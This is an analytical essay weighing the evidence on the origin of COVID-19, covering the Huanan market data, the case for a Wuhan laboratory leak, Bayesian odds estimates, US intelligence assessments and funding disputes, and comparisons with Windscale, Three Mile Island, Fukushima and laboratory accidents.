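*Animal sales from Wuhan wet markets immediately prior to the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of wild-animal sales that began in May 2017 and happened to continue until November 2019. Worobey and colleagues list live raccoon dogs, hog badgers and red foxes among the animals on sale at the Huanan market in November 2019. Raccoon dogs interest investigators most because they can carry SARS-like viruses.

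Between January and March 2020, Chinese investigators took 457 samples from animals in and around the market and 923 from surfaces, drains and equipment. The animal samples were all negative, but 73 of the others contained the virus. Five of the positive samples came from one stall that had sold live mammals, where investigators swabbed objects including a metal cage and two carts. No one had reported a human case at that stall.

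In 2024 Alexander Crits-Christoph and colleagues published an analysis of the genetic data that China had released the year before. They found traces of raccoon dogs, bamboo rats and palm civets in samples from the wildlife stalls, and some of these samples also contained large amounts of the virus. The raccoon dogs' genetic type matched animals from central or southern China. SAGO regards this as the most compelling evidence so far of a possible spillover from animals. But it shows only that susceptible animals and the virus had been in the same places, and the virus there could have come from infected people.

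The biologist Jesse Bloom tested the connection more directly and found, as Weissman reports, that samples with more genetic material from a suspected host did not tend to contain more of the virus. Four other coronaviruses in the same samples, all known animal viruses, did tend to be more abundant where there was more material from their hosts. This is evidence against the idea that the virus in the samples came from animals. It is weaker evidence about how the outbreak began, because investigators took the first samples at the turn of the year, when infected people had been in the market for weeks. An infected raccoon dog sold in November might have left no detectable pattern in those samples.

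Critics also point out that the part of the market with the most positive samples contained toilets and a room for card games and mahjong, where people could easily have infected one another. Worobey and colleagues had allowed for the heavier sampling of that area and for the distance to the nearest human case, and still found that samples nearer to live-mammal stalls were more likely to be positive. However, their analysis cannot rule out the toilets as an explanation for the cluster of positive samples.

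Nobody has found an infected animal that could have started the outbreak. Weissman stresses that Chinese scientists reported negative results from more than 80,000 animal samples, whereas investigators found the animals that passed SARS to people. But the testing was less thorough than that total suggests. One published study tested 1,941 game animals, of which only 95 were raccoon dogs, and most came from the wild rather than the farms that SAGO wanted tested. Wildlife farms in western Hubei, the province around Wuhan, released, sold or killed nearly a million animals in early 2020, apparently without testing them for the virus. After SARS, farms and markets stayed open for more than a year, so scientists could still find infected animals.

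### The circumstantial case for a laboratory

The outbreak began in a city with a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses, and the closest known wild relatives of the virus live more than 1,000 kilometres away, in southern China and Laos. In one study, WIV's scientists used Wuhan residents as a comparison group because they did not expect people there to have been exposed to such viruses. Shi Zhengli, who leads the coronavirus work at WIV, said she had never expected an outbreak like this in Wuhan. This is the strongest part of the case for a laboratory origin, but it is weakened by the city's other connections with bats. Hubei has caves with bats that carry SARS-related viruses, and the Huanan market bought animals from farms in the province.

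Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, with the strictest precautions at level 4. According to *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (Weissman, 2026), messages between American scientists and their partners show a plan to save money by doing much of a proposed coronavirus project in Wuhan at level 2. One of the Americans, Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina, warned that researchers in the United States would "likely freak out". WIV scientists have since reported work on another newly found bat virus at level 2 with some extra precautions. SAGO recommended that countries consider placing such viruses in a higher risk group. Weaker precautions would make an accident more likely, but they are not evidence that one happened.

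The project in those messages was called DEFUSE. In 2018 the EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, asked the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to fund it. The partners were WIV, the University of North Carolina and a medical school in Singapore. They wanted to learn which SARS-like bat viruses might threaten people, and part of the plan involved altered viruses. DARPA turned the proposal down.

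How people interpret DEFUSE depends on whether they think some of the work went ahead anyway. Weissman puts the chance of that at about 80 percent. He notes that WIV kept receiving American money for related research and later won a Chinese grant on much the same subject. When the magazine *Der Spiegel* asked Shi whether the work had started, she said she did not want to answer. Campaigners sent SAGO reports based on the proposal, but SAGO thought these contained much speculation and no new data. The proposal shows that the scientists were interested in this kind of research and thought it feasible, but not that they carried it out, let alone that they had this particular virus.

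In 2021 the US State Department said it had reason to believe that several WIV researchers had fallen ill in autumn 2019, with symptoms consistent with either COVID-19 or a seasonal illness. Many people catch a cold or flu in autumn, so these illnesses are very weak evidence without test results. A 2021 review by the virologist Edward Holmes and others reported, citing private communications, that one researcher named in some lab-leak theories had tested negative in 2020, including for antibodies. China has refused to share staff health records that might settle the matter.

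The largest gap in the case for a laboratory origin is that nobody has produced evidence that WIV had the virus, or a close precursor of it, before the outbreak. The closest relative WIV is known to have held came from a bat sampled in 2013 and shares 96.1 percent of its genome with the pandemic virus. The two genomes differ at more than a thousand positions, and SAGO considers the bat virus too distant to be the source. American intelligence analysts expected a direct precursor to be more than 99 percent similar. WIV could have held a virus that it never disclosed, but so far that is only a possibility.

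No known patient proves either explanation. In their 2023 review, *A Critical Analysis of the Evidence for the SARS-CoV-2 Origin Hypotheses*, Alwine, Casadevall and colleagues note that none of the 174 documented patients from December 2019 was a scientist working on bat coronaviruses. None of the known market patients was identified as a wildlife vendor either. The records almost certainly miss many people who had mild symptoms or none, so these absences are weak evidence against either explanation.

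### What the experts concluded

In its June 2025 assessment, SAGO concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggests an animal origin, either directly from bats or through another species, but it could not say whether the first infection occurred at the Huanan market. It said it could not properly assess a laboratory accident without the missing records, so it did not find one improbable.

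The group was not unanimous. Three members, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked not to be listed as authors, and a fourth asked the same and resigned. One of the 23 who signed objected to considering a laboratory incident. The same 23 scientists summarised their work in Nature the following February, in *COVID's origins: what we do and don't know* (Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues, 2026).

Some of the scientists behind the market studies are more confident. In the University of Sydney's *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (2025), Holmes and three colleagues cited SAGO's assessment as further support for an animal origin and accused journalists of false balance. SAGO did find an animal origin best supported by the available data, but that finding is weaker than it sounds because much of the data relevant to a laboratory origin is unavailable.

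For *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists from 47 countries. On average, they put the probability of a research accident at about 21 percent. About one in five thought a non-natural origin was at least 50 percent likely. The survey is a useful check on claims that scientists have settled the question, but it adds no new evidence about the virus, and the respondents answered before McCowan published his 2025 paper.

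### How far the evidence should move an opinion

The disagreement is easier to follow in terms of odds. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 4 for a laboratory, which is a probability of 20 percent. If the evidence is three times as likely after a laboratory accident as after a market spillover, the new odds are

1/4 × 3 = 3/4, or a probability of 3/7, about 43 percent.

If the evidence is instead three times as likely after a market spillover, they are

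1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, or a probability of 1/13, about 8 percent.

These numbers are invented, but they show how two reasonable people could start with the same opinion and end up far apart because they disagree about the map of early cases and the market swabs. Neither would be close to certain. To reach 95 percent for a laboratory origin from the same starting point, a person would need evidence that favoured it by a factor of 76.

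Weissman claims to have evidence of about that strength. In the paper on Bayesian odds, he puts the yearly chance of an animal starting an outbreak of a SARS-like virus at 1 in 20, because it had happened once in about 20 years. For a laboratory, he multiplies three guesses to get roughly 1 in 140: the chance that work like DEFUSE went ahead (0.8), that it produced a highly transmissible virus (0.1), and that the virus escaped within a year (at least 0.1). His starting odds are therefore about 7 to 1 against a laboratory. He then estimates that an outbreak is 80 times as likely to begin in Wuhan after an accident in this research as after a natural spillover somewhere in the region, which moves the odds to about 11 to 1 (80/7) in favour of a laboratory. He lowers this to 5 to 1 because the starting odds are so uncertain, then raises it again based on later evidence, including the failure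 to find an infected animal.

Weissman's odds of 11 to 1 depend heavily on two guesses of 0.1. If both were 0.03, the odds would fall to about even, and there is no historical record to show which figure is better. He also leaves out of his main observations the cluster at the market, which he considers nearly worthless as evidence. Someone who thought the cluster ten times as likely after a market spillover as after a laboratory leak would cut the odds tenfold. Weissman says that published analyses of this kind vary widely, mostly because of a few extreme factors. He is probably right that the outbreak's start in Wuhan is evidence for a laboratory origin, but his figure of 5 to 1 is much less secure.

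### What each answer would imply for research

If a research accident caused the pandemic, the type of accident would determine which work was to blame. If a scientist caught a natural virus in a cave, that would be a reason to reconsider how researchers collect samples. If an altered virus escaped, that would bear on gain-of-function research, a broad and disputed label for work that gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. An animal origin with no research accident would direct attention to farms and the wildlife trade.

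A market origin would not show that virus research is safe, and would leave its risk largely unknown. If research caused no pandemic in the roughly 20 years since SARS, the annual risk could be anywhere from zero to quite high. Even at 14 percent a year, the chance of getting through 20 years without such a pandemic is 0.86²⁰, or about 5 percent. If research caused one pandemic in that time, the simplest estimate is 5 percent a year, and very low figures become hard to believe. At 0.25 percent a year, for example, the chance of at least one in 20 years would be only about 5 percent. A laboratory origin would therefore mainly rule out the lowest estimates.

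Regulators have to act before anyone knows how the pandemic began. The WHO puts its toll at 20 million deaths or more. If the probability that a research accident caused it is 8 percent, the expected number of deaths from such research is 0.08 × 20 million = 1.6 million, or 80,000 a year over 20 years. If the probability is 43 percent, the figure is 430,000 a year. These averages don't account for the benefits of the research or show which projects are dangerous, but even the lower one justifies spending a good deal on laboratory safety.

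## Intelligence assessments and the American part in the dispute

The American government, like China's, has a stake in how the pandemic began. It helped fund coronavirus research at WIV, and since 2025 the White House has presented a laboratory origin as fact. American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin, and only the FBI has reported more than low confidence in its answer.

### American money in Wuhan

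In 2014 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), then under Anthony Fauci, gave the EcoHealth Alliance a five-year grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. NIAID is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. By 2019 EcoHealth had passed about $600,000 of the grant to WIV. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, later put WIV's total federal funding at about $1.4 million, including foreign aid money.

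In October 2014 the US government paused funding for research that might make SARS-like viruses more dangerous. NIAID staff asked EcoHealth in 2016 whether part of its project fell under the pause, and accepted its argument that it did not. They required EcoHealth to stop that work and tell them at once if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIAID reached a similar judgement after a review system replaced the pause, so no panel from outside the agency examined the project.

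The condition depended on EcoHealth's reporting. The report on the grant's fifth year was due in September 2019, but EcoHealth did not file it until August 2021. The NIH then told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly an experiment in which an altered virus made mice sicker than the original did. EcoHealth answered that it had disclosed the data in 2018 and that the NIH's computer system had locked it out when it tried to file the later report. The NIH found no sign of a lockout. But the NIH had allowed the report to remain overdue for nearly two years, and in January 2023 the health department's inspector general faulted both organisations for poor monitoring.

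The NIH also asked for WIV's laboratory notebooks and never got them. In 2023 the health department barred WIV from federal funding for ten years. In January 2025 it barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years, citing the late report, the undisclosed result and the failure to obtain WIV's records. It made no finding about the origin of the virus.

The American grant to WIV is not evidence that the grant caused the pandemic. It did so only if a research-related incident started the pandemic, the research was part of the American project, and WIV could not or would not have done that work with other money. Nobody has established even the first of these conditions. The NIH says the viruses studied under its grant were too different from the pandemic virus to have become it. That statement covers the viruses EcoHealth reported, and the NIH cannot rule out that WIV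 had others.

Disagreement over what counts as "gain-of-function" research has made the NIH's funding of work at WIV harder to discuss. Fauci told senators in 2021 that the NIH had not funded gain-of-function research there, relying on a narrow official definition. In 2024 Lawrence Tabak, then the NIH's deputy director, told a House committee that it had, if the term was used generically. Much of the argument over whether Fauci lied depends on which definition a person applies.

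### What low and moderate confidence mean

American intelligence agencies judge how likely something is separately from how good the evidence is, but journalists often conflate the two. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but too thin or too poorly corroborated for higher confidence. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary or doubtful, or that the sources have serious problems.

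An analyst might therefore think, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin is 60 percent likely, and change that estimate to 40 or 80 percent after reading one good new report. "Low confidence in a laboratory leak" does not mean that the analyst thinks a leak is unlikely.

Counting agencies is also misleading. If five agencies each had separate evidence that favoured an animal origin by a factor of 1.5, someone who began with even odds would end at 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88 percent. If all five had relied on the same evidence, the odds would be 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent. The real agencies shared most of their intelligence, so the second figure is the better guide to how strongly their agreement supports a conclusion.

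### The agencies' positions

In May 2021 President Joe Biden gave the intelligence agencies 90 days to review the evidence. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments for the director of national intelligence, led the review.

| Date | Who | Position | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Animal origin, low confidence | A summary, then a longer declassified report without the underlying intelligence |
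| August 2021 | The FBI, which the report did not name | Laboratory, moderate confidence | A brief explanation in the same report |
| August 2021 | The CIA and two other agencies | Undecided | A brief explanation in the same report |
| Early 2023 | Energy Department | Moved from undecided to laboratory, low confidence | Nothing official at first; newspapers reported the change |
| June 2023 | All the agencies | Four and the Council for an animal, the FBI and Energy Department for a laboratory, the CIA and one other undecided | A short report on WIV |
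| January 2025 | CIA | Research-related origin more likely, low confidence | A short statement |
| March 2025 | Germany's foreign intelligence service, in an assessment from 2020 | Laboratory, 80 to 95 percent likely | Newspaper reports only |

The agencies that favoured an animal origin gave weight to signs that Chinese officials had not known of the virus beforehand, and to the many ways people come into contact with infected animals. The FBI stressed how risky WIV's work was. Outsiders cannot check any of this intelligence. In 2021 all the agencies agreed that the virus was not a biological weapon, and most thought, with low confidence, that it had not been engineered.

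According to the June 2023 report, the agencies could not link WIV researchers' illnesses in autumn 2019 to COVID-19, and they had no sign that the institute had held the virus or a close precursor before the outbreak. The Energy Department and the FBI favoured a laboratory origin for different reasons, which the report did not give.

The German figures look the most impressive but are the hardest to assess. *Die Zeit* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that the service had drawn on public material and unpublished Chinese research, and that successive chancellors' offices had kept the result secret. Without seeing that material, outsiders cannot tell whether 80 to 95 percent reflects strong evidence or generous assumptions.

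### How the CIA changed its view

The CIA issued its statement two days after John Ratcliffe, a long-standing supporter of the laboratory explanation, became its director. The CIA had settled on its new position under Biden, though the timing made it look like a political decision. James Erdman, a CIA officer who led a later inquiry into the origin for the director of national intelligence, gave a much longer history to a Senate committee on 13 May 2026. The Republican committee chairmen Paul and Johnson (2026) sent Erdman's written testimony to Ratcliffe the next day.

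According to Erdman, the CIA changed its assessment from a laboratory origin to no conclusion between 12 and 17 August 2021, and his team found no document explaining why. When Biden later asked a CIA scientist for an opinion, the scientist replied that the analysis rested on five scientific pillars, all of which favoured a laboratory origin.

Erdman says new information arrived in 2022, and eight of the ten CIA analysts on a new review then favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence. A day after their draft went to senior managers, another intelligence report seemed to contradict it, and managers told the team to reassess. In March 2023 six of the seven technical experts still favoured a laboratory origin. Managers without that expertise changed the conclusion to "we may never precisely know the origin of SARS-CoV-2", and someone made edits at 1:53 a.m. Two analysts complained to the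 agency's ombudsman. Erdman says the CIA then damaged the careers of dissenters.

He says senior leaders told the analysts in November 2024 to choose one explanation or the other, although there was no significant new evidence. If so, the CIA's change of position in January 2025 adds little to the case for a laboratory origin and mostly reflects what many of its analysts had thought for two years.

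Erdman testified under oath and gave details that others could check. But much of his account of 2022 and 2023 came from other whistleblowers, and he says the CIA refused to hand over documents that might have confirmed or refuted it. The contradictory report also gave managers a defensible reason to pause, though not to override their experts months later. Erdman's judgement is also open to question, because in his statement he credits doctors with "curing COVID-19" with cheap alternative treatments and calls a pandemic exercise held in October 2019 "curiously similar" to what followed.

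The CIA dismissed the hearing as political theatre. NTD's *CIA Analysts Believed COVID-19 Came From Lab, Leaders Buried Assessments* reported that the agency's spokeswoman also said the virus "most likely originated from a lab leak". The agency's published position was the same, but it included the words "low confidence".

### The White House page and Gabbard's files

In April 2025 the White House replaced a government page about COVID-19 tests and vaccines with one arguing for a laboratory origin. The new page, *Lab Leak* (2025), makes five points: an unnatural feature in the virus, a single introduction into people, risky research in Wuhan, sick researchers at WIV, and the lack of proof of a natural origin. Only the point about risky research has good support. SAGO rejects the claim of an unnatural feature, and the other three are too weak or disputed to justify the page's certainty.

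Tulsi Gabbard went further on 18 June 2026, when, in one of her last acts as director of national intelligence, her office (ODNI) released 67 documents under the headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Five days later, Renée DiResta went through the documents in *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove* (2026), an article for the national security publication Lawfare.

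| Gabbard's claim about Fauci | DiResta's reading of the documents |
|---|---|
| He funded research that caused the pandemic | American money reached work involving WIV, as people already knew. No document links that work to the virus |
| He manipulated the intelligence assessments | He attended an expert meeting in February 2020, received a briefing in June 2021 and recommended scientists to consult |
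| He lied to Congress about his contacts with intelligence agencies | He told the same hearing that the agencies had briefed him |
| He and his allies silenced dissent | No document shows it. One official did fear dismissal, because of angry Republican lawmakers |

DiResta's tone is scornful, but her first claim, the one in the headline, is plainly right. ODNI's *Document Index* (2026) doesn't inspire confidence in the selection either. It includes a campaign group's press release and a student project, lists one meeting agenda twice, and dates one email to 26 July 2026, more than a month after the release. The most interesting item is a May 2020 report from Lawrence Livermore, an Energy Department laboratory, which found that WIV had the conditions needed to modify such a virus. That finding shows opportunity, but it is far from showing that anyone made this virus.

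On the second claim, DiResta may go too far in the other direction. She concludes that officials kept their distance from Fauci, quoting one who asked in July 2021 whether they should follow a policymaker's advice on whom to consult. Erdman describes what may be the same exchange and adds that the officer in charge said to treat Fauci as a subject expert, and that the agencies pursued his suggestions. However, the agencies had already met or planned to meet some of the scientists he named, and they rejected him as an outside reviewer because he would seem to have a conflict of interest. He had some influence over whom they heard, but nobody has shown that he influenced their conclusions, and the FBI reached the opposite view in the same review.

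### The dispute over "Proximal Origin"

Much of the anger at Fauci goes back to a short article, *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2*, which Kristian Andersen, Edward Holmes, Robert Garry and two colleagues published in Nature Medicine on 17 March 2020. They wrote that the virus was "not a laboratory construct or a purposefully manipulated virus", and that they did not think "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". The second claim is much broader because it also covers the escape of a natural virus from a laboratory, which a genome cannot rule out.

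Officials and journalists cited the article as though it had settled the matter. The Lancet had already published a letter in which 27 scientists condemned "conspiracy theories" about an unnatural origin. Daszak had organised the letter, and the journal did not fully disclose his links with WIV until 2021. He also served on the WHO's joint study in Wuhan.

The critics' best evidence is the authors' messages to one another. On 1 February 2020 they joined a conference call with Fauci and Jeremy Farrar, who then ran the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder. Around then Andersen told his colleagues that an accidental escape was "friggin' likely". A month after publication he told his co-authors that they still could not fully rule out engineering, according to messages quoted by The Disinformation Chronicle, a newsletter hostile to the paper. In June 2020 he wrote of "some smoking(ish) guns"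 that made him uncomfortable. That message comes from 1,123 pages that Senator Rand Paul released in July 2026. Mahncke (2026), in *Fauci Toadies Privately Called Lab Leak Theory ‘Highly Likely’*, treats those pages as proof of deception.

Andersen and Garry defended the paper before a House committee in 2023. They said they had taken a laboratory origin seriously and changed their minds as they studied the data, including new data on pangolin viruses that shared a feature they had at first found suspicious. Andersen denied that Fauci had directed the conclusion. He also denied that an NIAID grant he received later in 2020 was a reward, since reviewers had scored the application before the pandemic. He and Garry had acknowledged in the paper that more data could shift the balance of evidence.

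The defence is reasonable on the question of engineering, where most intelligence agencies reached a similar view, and scientists are supposed to doubt their own conclusions in private. It is weaker for the sentence that called every laboratory scenario implausible. Scientists who still wondered about laboratory involvement in April should not have told the public that in March, or should have corrected themselves. They were overconfident on a matter of great public importance, but their messages don't show that they believed the opposite of what they published.

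In July 2023, *"Proximal Origins" Retraction Request #1*, from the campaign group Biosafety Now, asked Nature Medicine to withdraw the article. On 18 November 2026 the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, asked for an investigation of alleged ghostwriting and demanded details within 30 days. Sanders (2026) replies in *The NIH’s bluff must be called over its ghostwriting probe demand* that Bhattacharya's letter offers no evidence, and urges the journal to refuse. There is some evidence about Farrar, however. According to The Disinformation Chronicle's *The Office of Research Integrity Should Investigate Nature Medicine’s Corrupt “Proximal Origins”*, Garry thought Farrar "should be author". An omitted contributor would justify correcting the acknowledgements but would not by itself make the science wrong.

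### Investigating one's own institutions

American institutions did conceal things. In August 2026 David Morens, a former senior adviser to Fauci, pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States (Etzel, *Former Fauci aide pleads guilty to COVID-19 conspiracy*, 2026). He had plotted to hide federal records related to research on the virus's origin (ABC News, *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records*, 2026). Hiding such records is a crime whatever they contain, so his plea, like the Chinese refusals, is weak evidence about where the virus came from.

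In the United States, unlike in China, other people had the power and the motive to expose him. Journalists sued for grant documents, an inspector general audited the agency that had paid for the research, and a House committee published officials' private emails. In May 2024, both parties attacked EcoHealth's conduct at a hearing, and the Biden administration suspended the organization's funding. The intelligence agencies could disagree in public. No comparable body in China has published WIV's records or contradicted the government's account.

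These checks were slow and depended on people who wanted a particular answer. In 2020 the government relied for advice on the scientists and officials closest to the research, who had reason to hope that it was not to blame. By 2025 people with the opposite interest ran the government. Bhattacharya, whose agency is now pressing Nature Medicine, was among the scientists whom a previous NIH director dismissed as "fringe" in 2020 for opposing lockdowns. An official who has already announced the answer is badly placed to lead an inquiry, and witnesses have less reason to cooperate. At a Senate hearing on 29 July 2026, Fauci used his constitutional right not to answer (Boggs, 2026, *Fauci invokes the Fifth Amendment at Senate hearing on COVID-19 pandemic origins*). His refusal left the senators with less information, though it is not an admission of guilt.

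Opinion has continued to shift without much new evidence. *This is Going to Surprise Some People* (Turley, 2026) reported in August that Ashish Jha, who coordinated Biden's COVID-19 response, now thinks a leak from WIV is the most likely explanation. His change of mind at least shows that Americans no longer divide neatly by party on the question.

More documents could come out. In 2023 Congress voted unanimously to declassify information on links between WIV and the pandemic, and Erdman says the agencies ignored thousands of relevant pages. ODNI now says it cannot release more. Erdman, who has since retired, disputes this in Kamb (2026), *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, arguing that the reports he saw were still readable after censors removed the sensitive parts. Publishing them would let outsiders judge why the agencies disagree, but it would not replace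 the notebooks and health records in Wuhan, which no American court or committee can compel anyone to produce.

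## Accidents in other countries and the test of the secrecy argument

Soviet concealment contributed to the Chernobyl accident, and Chinese officials wasted time in January 2020. Judging whether authoritarian states have more or worse technological accidents than democracies requires comparing accidents under both. *Airborne Radioiodine*, a review of how radioactive iodine spreads, lists four reactor accidents that released enough of it to matter for public health: Windscale in 1957, Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. All but Chernobyl happened under elected governments.

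Democracies also run most of the world's reactors, so their share of the accidents doesn't show that they run them badly. If they accounted for four fifths of the world's reactor operation (a rough guess), equal accident rates would give them 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 of the four accidents. With only four accidents, one more or less would change the answer, so the details of each case are more useful than the count.

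### The withheld report on Windscale

The Windscale reactors, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for British nuclear weapons. Their graphite stored energy as neutrons struck it, and the operators released this energy from time to time by heating the core. In October 1957 they heated the core a second time too soon, with too few instruments to see what was happening inside, and the fuel caught fire.

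The fire released about 1,800 terabecquerels of iodine-131, roughly a thousandth of what later escaped from Chernobyl. McNally, Wakeford and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* how officials tested local milk, found it contaminated and banned its distribution in the worst-affected area for about six weeks. About three million litres of milk were poured away.

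Earlier estimates cited in the same study give an idea of what the ban achieved. The collective dose to people's thyroids across Europe was about 26,000 person-grays (a gray measures the energy that tissue absorbs from radiation), and perhaps 60 thyroid cancers would follow. That is 60 / 26,000, or 0.0023 cancers per person-gray. People in Cumbria within 50 kilometres of the plant received 3,200 person-grays, so

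3,200 × 0.0023 ≈ 7 cancers.

The ban roughly halved the dose there, so it prevented roughly another seven cancers. This estimate assumes that nobody in the banned area drank the milk, but some children evidently did, since the highest dose measured in a child was 160 milligrays. McNally and colleagues then counted the cancers that occurred from 1981 to 2020 among people born in the two more contaminated areas between 1950 and 1958. They found five cases, compared with about seven expected from the rate in the rest of Cumbria. With so few cases, they could not rule out an increase of about half.

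The government was less forthcoming about the cause. On 8 November 1957 the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, promised Parliament "the fullest possible information" and published a "less technical version" of the inquiry report (Hansard, 1957). The inquiry's chairman, William Penney, had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb. Secret papers released 30 years later showed that Macmillan had ordered the report rewritten after warnings that the original would damage confidence in the nuclear industry (Learning on Screen, *Windscale accident papers released*, 1988). According to the environmental group Bellona, he also feared a delay to British nuclear weapons.

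Michael Spicer, an energy minister, told Parliament that the released files contained nothing new about the causes or effects of the fire (Hansard (1988)). He may have been right, since the 1957 version did describe the operation that went wrong, but for 30 years nobody outside the government could check it against the original. According to Bellona, official estimates of the health effects, 32 deaths and at least 260 cancers, took 25 years to appear. In 2007 scientists doubled the estimate of how much radioactive material had escaped (Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007)). *Mortality and cancer registration experience of the Sellafield workers* (2010), a 50-year follow-up of workers involved in the fire, found no measurable effect on their health but warns that the group was too small to reveal minor effects.

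Harold Davies, a member of Parliament, asked Macmillan in 1957 to set up a completely independent committee for any future accident. Macmillan replied that almost all the real experts worked, in one way or another, for the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale. An independent medical committee did comment on the measures to protect the public. But Windscale was close to being a centrally controlled institution inside a democracy, and the British government depended on the builders' judgement of the reactor about as much as the Soviet government did in 1986.

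### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open while control room instruments indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped as steam. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the operators had no gauge for the water level in the vessel that held the core. Because another reading suggested that there was plenty of water, they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

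Nobody had kept the danger secret. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors then wrote a memo asking it to send plants clearer instructions, but it still had not done so when the valve stuck in Pennsylvania. Much the same happened to the Soviet designers' letter about control rods. *Three Mile Island*, a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that the NRC had also known for some time about many of the deficiencies that investigators found, but considered most of them unimportant.

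The roughly two million people around the plant received an average dose of about one millirem, or 0.00001 sieverts. By the method used to project deaths from Chernobyl, the expected number of additional cancer deaths is

2,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.05 = 1.

At Three Mile Island, the strong containment building did more than openness to limit the release of radiation. The company that ran the plant was not especially candid, but the public knew of the accident within hours. On the first afternoon, Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor told reporters that the situation was more complex than the company had led officials to believe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later placed at least two resident inspectors at every plant and required operators to report significant events immediately.

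At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power on 11 March 2011, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO, the plant's operator, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but had not built defences against one. In 2012 it admitted that it had introduced no new measures against severe accidents since 2002. The University of Chicago's *Fukushima operator admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012) records that managers had worried new measures would make local people doubt the plant's safety and "add momentum to anti-nuclear movements". The prospect of public scrutiny, which is supposed to encourage safety improvements, discouraged them at TEPCO. Soviet managers had much less reason to fear protesters.

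Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which called the Fukushima accident man-made. Its ten members included a seismologist, a journalist and a local resident, and they held 900 hours of hearings. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that they found "regulatory capture", meaning that TEPCO had come to control the agency meant to oversee it. The regulator also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as the Soviet nuclear safety committee had belonged to the ministry that developed the RBMK reactor.

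TEPCO also concealed how bad the accident was. For two months it spoke of "core damage", although officials knew that meltdowns had probably occurred. Investigators hired by the company found that its president, Masataka Shimizu, had sent a colleague a handwritten note during a press conference, saying that the prime minister's office did not want him to say "core meltdown". The investigators never found the note, and Shimizu's memory of the matter was poor, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The prime minister of the time denied giving any such instruction. TEPCO apologised in June 2016 (TEPCO, 2016), and Naomi Hirose, its president by then, told reporters, "I would say it was a coverup" (CTV News' *Japan utility delay in declaring meltdown was coverup*).

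The choice of words probably did little physical harm, because the government began evacuating people on the first evening. The government did more damage by failing to publish its forecasts of where the wind would carry the fallout, because some residents fled in that direction. Radiation killed nobody in the short term, but local authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths to the hardships of the evacuation. In 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with a more independent one.

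### Laboratory accidents under different governments

Laboratories allow a somewhat fairer comparison, because many countries study the same dangerous organisms.

| Accident | Cause | Harm | Disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | Anthrax spores escaped from a military plant, reportedly because of a missing filter | At least 66 deaths | Officials blamed tainted meat; President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military cause in 1992 | No public reforms |
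| Beijing, China, 2004 | Researchers caught SARS at the national virology institute | Nine infections in the spring outbreak, one of them fatal | About a month after the first of these patients fell ill | Senior officials resigned; new national rules on laboratory safety |
| Pirbright, Britain, 2007 | Foot-and-mouth virus leaked from old drains at a site shared by a public institute and a vaccine company | Eight infected farms | Outbreak announced at once; report on the source in five weeks | Inspection moved from the agriculture ministry to the safety regulator |
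| CDC laboratories, United States, 2014 | Staff sent out anthrax they wrongly thought was dead; a separate error contaminated a flu sample | About 75 staff possibly exposed to anthrax; nobody fell ill | Days for the anthrax, over six weeks for the flu error | Shipments stopped; a pause in some research funding |
| Lanzhou, China, 2019 | A vaccine plant used expired disinfectant and released the bacteria that cause brucellosis | More than 10,000 people infected | First cases after about four months, full scale after more than a year | Licences revoked, managers punished, victims compensated |

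Sverdlovsk is the best evidence for the secrecy argument. The authorities knew the disease was anthrax and treated people for it. But the KGB removed medical records, and Soviet doctors persuaded several American scientists that tainted meat was a plausible cause. Two local pathologists hid their notes and tissue samples, which later showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an American team mapped where the victims had been and found that nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Without the pathologists and the end of the regime, the false explanation might have survived.

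*Pandemic Roulette*, a Georgetown Security Studies Review essay that favours a permanent ban on dangerous gain-of-function research, draws a different lesson from Sverdlovsk. It says the plant had extensive precautions and concludes that no containment is perfect. It makes the same point about Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, who died of smallpox in 1978. The virus almost certainly came from a laboratory on the floor below, but nobody has established how it reached her. The two cases show that such accidents happen under very different governments, but not how often they happen.

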